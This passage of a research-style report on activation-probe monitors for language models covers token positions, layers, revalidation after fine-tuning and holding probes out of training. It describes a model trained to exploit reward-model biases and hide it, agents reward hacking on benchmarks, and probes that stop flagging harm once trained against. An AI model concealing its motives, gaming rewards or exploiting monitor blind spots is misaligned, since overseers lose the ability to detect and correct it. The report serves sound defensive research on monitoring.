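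For that probe, varied training data matters more than a better position. Mishra and colleagues found that monitors at the request's last token did poorly on requests reworded to disguise harm, so the probe's training data should include disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. The threshold also matters. On requests from other benchmarks, Cao and colleagues' probe still mostly ranked harmful requests above ordinary ones, and it flagged only 1% to 6% of harmless requests written to look harmful. Its threshold was evidently too high for the new prompts, and setting a lower one using the operator's own traffic should catch more harmful requests.

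A second probe at the template's last token would catch some of the harmful requests the first one misses. In the original models, it flagged nearly all the unfamiliar harmful requests, but it also flagged many harmless ones written to look harmful. Escalating a request when either probe fires reduces misses but combines both probes' false alarms, so it suits a first layer whose flags go to a reviewer better than a filter that blocks requests outright.

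When the probe at the request's last token rates a request harmful but the probe at the template's last token rates it harmless, the model may be about to answer it. In models with weakened refusal, the harmful requests that the model answered still averaged a score of 0.95 at the request's last token, but the average had fallen to 0.39 at the template's last token. These averages don't show how many false alarms would result from flagging every request on which the probes disagree in this way.

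The choice of layer can matter just as much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Explanations of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned this motive, while explanations from two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the motive. Using probes at several layers takes little extra compute and reduces the risk of missing a signal, particularly for properties more abstract than harmfulness.

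### Checking the monitor after each update

Duan recommends that developers revalidate every probe after any training that changes the weights, because frozen probes often lost accuracy after fine-tuning. After quantisation, Duan recommends only spot checks. The revalidation rule should apply to each finished model and not to each training recipe, because a probe that passed on one run could fail on the next run of the same recipe. Cao and colleagues repeated every combination of model and data with three random seeds, and harmful compliance differed between the seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. In four of the 40 combinations, some seeds lost refusal and others kept it, and the signal at the template's last token was weaker in the runs that lost it.

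A developer with many probes can decide which to check first. Duan trained a predictor to estimate each probe's loss from facts known before the update, such as its layer, its starting accuracy and the kind of training planned. Rechecking the 30% of probes that the predictor ranked highest found up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than the best alternative, which used past averages. The predictor worked well on new kinds of update, but on a new model it barely beat the averages. Because Duan had only two models, developers should use such a ranking to order their checks, not to skip any.

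Recall at a low false positive rate is a better measure to track than AUROC. Across all of Duan's updates, the harmfulness probe typically lost about four times as much recall at 1% false positives as AUROC. Which probe was damaged most also depends on the measure: it was the privacy probe by AUROC and the high-stakes probe by recall.

Recall at a strict threshold takes more data to measure, because only a few harmless prompts determine the threshold. Duan's test sets held at most about 150 harmless prompts each, so one or two prompts determined the 1% level, and the recall figures are noisy. Estimating a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.4 percentage points takes about 2,500 harmless prompts. Most operators have plenty of harmless traffic, so collecting these prompts is easier than collecting harmful examples.

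When a probe fails the check, the pattern of the failure indicates what to do.

| Result on the updated model | Likely change | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The old threshold flags fewer harmful and fewer harmless prompts, but recall at a reset threshold is unchanged | All scores fell together | Reset the threshold |
| Recall falls even at a reset threshold, and a refitted probe restores it | The signal rotated | Realign or refit |
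| Recall falls even at a reset threshold, and a refitted probe does little better | The signal weakened at that position | Read another token or layer |

Shire and Kim's update of Mistral fits the first row, and most of Duan's cases fit the second. In Cao and colleagues' models, the template's last token fits partly in the second row and partly in the third, because refitting recovered only about half of the lost separation.

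Duan's realignment maps the new activations back to the old ones. It takes less work than refitting the probe because it needs no labels. It requires the old model, or its stored activations for a fixed set of ordinary prompts, so developers should save one or the other before each update. Realignment also keeps the old probe's blind spots. Refitting takes more work, but it lets the developer add attacks discovered since the probe was built. Jayabahu's experiments showed that refitting a deception probe requires examples of the model lying as well as telling the truth.

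### Keeping some probes out of training

Once a probe has influenced training, its score is no longer independent evidence that the training worked. After Mistral was trained through a probe for 400 updates, the original probe mostly ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A developer with no other probe might have seen it stop flagging answers and concluded that the model no longer gave harmful ones.

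Developers can still train with probes, which improved honesty in some experiments. But they should reserve other probes for evaluation, fit those probes on different data and at different layers, and not use their results to choose which model to release. Two probes of the same model can miss the same problems, so some checks should use other methods, such as natural language explanations of activations or human review of a sample of replies.

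Some experts want to train models to be easier to oversee. Many of those consulted for *Loss of Oversight* thought this could become central as chains of thought grow less reliable, although most of the methods are at an early stage. They disagreed about whether models trained this way would remain easier to oversee in real use, because a model could learn to be transparent only in situations where training rewards it. Running a probe on ordinary traffic could provide evidence, as long as the probe was not used in the training.

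### Small models and clean prompts

Most of these recommendations rest on results from open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, tested on short English requests. Frontier models are larger, train for longer and receive messier input, so there is a serious concern that the results may not transfer to them.

There is some reassuring evidence that probes work on large models. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, tested them on three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the models' attempts at common agent benchmarks. It needed only simple synthetic examples of code to find a direction in the activations that accompanied the cheating. The probes caught cases that language models reading the chain of thought had missed, and they generalised well beyond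 their training data.

Goodfire's results show that large models trained by their developers in the ordinary way carry signals that simple probes can read. But Goodfire tested only finished models, so its results don't show whether a probe built before a round of training would work after it. Monitoring is also easier when at least half of the attempts are bad than when one in a thousand is. Within the range of sizes that Cao and colleagues tested, there is no sign that the damage grows with model size. Their largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost the least separation at the template's last token, but fine-tuning also raised its harmful compliance by only 11 to 20 points.

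The objection about clean prompts is stronger. On requests from other sources, even the probe at the request's last token lost some of its separation where refusal had weakened. Monitors that read the model's replies may do worse. In 12 of Duan's cases, a frozen probe that read the response lost 0.082 AUROC, while one that read the prompt lost 0.030. Agents produce long sequences of replies and tool results, and OpenAI's probes read every token the model generates. The figures for short prompts may therefore understate how quickly such probes degrade.

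These doubts matter more for some recommendations than for others. Rechecking a probe after training, measuring recall on the requests that the model answers and holding some probes back all test how a monitor performs, so they make sense whatever the result. The recommendation to prefer the request's last token depends on one set of experiments, which used supervised fine-tuning on harmless data. Before relying on it, an operator should compare both tokens on its own model and traffic, including after a round of refusal training.
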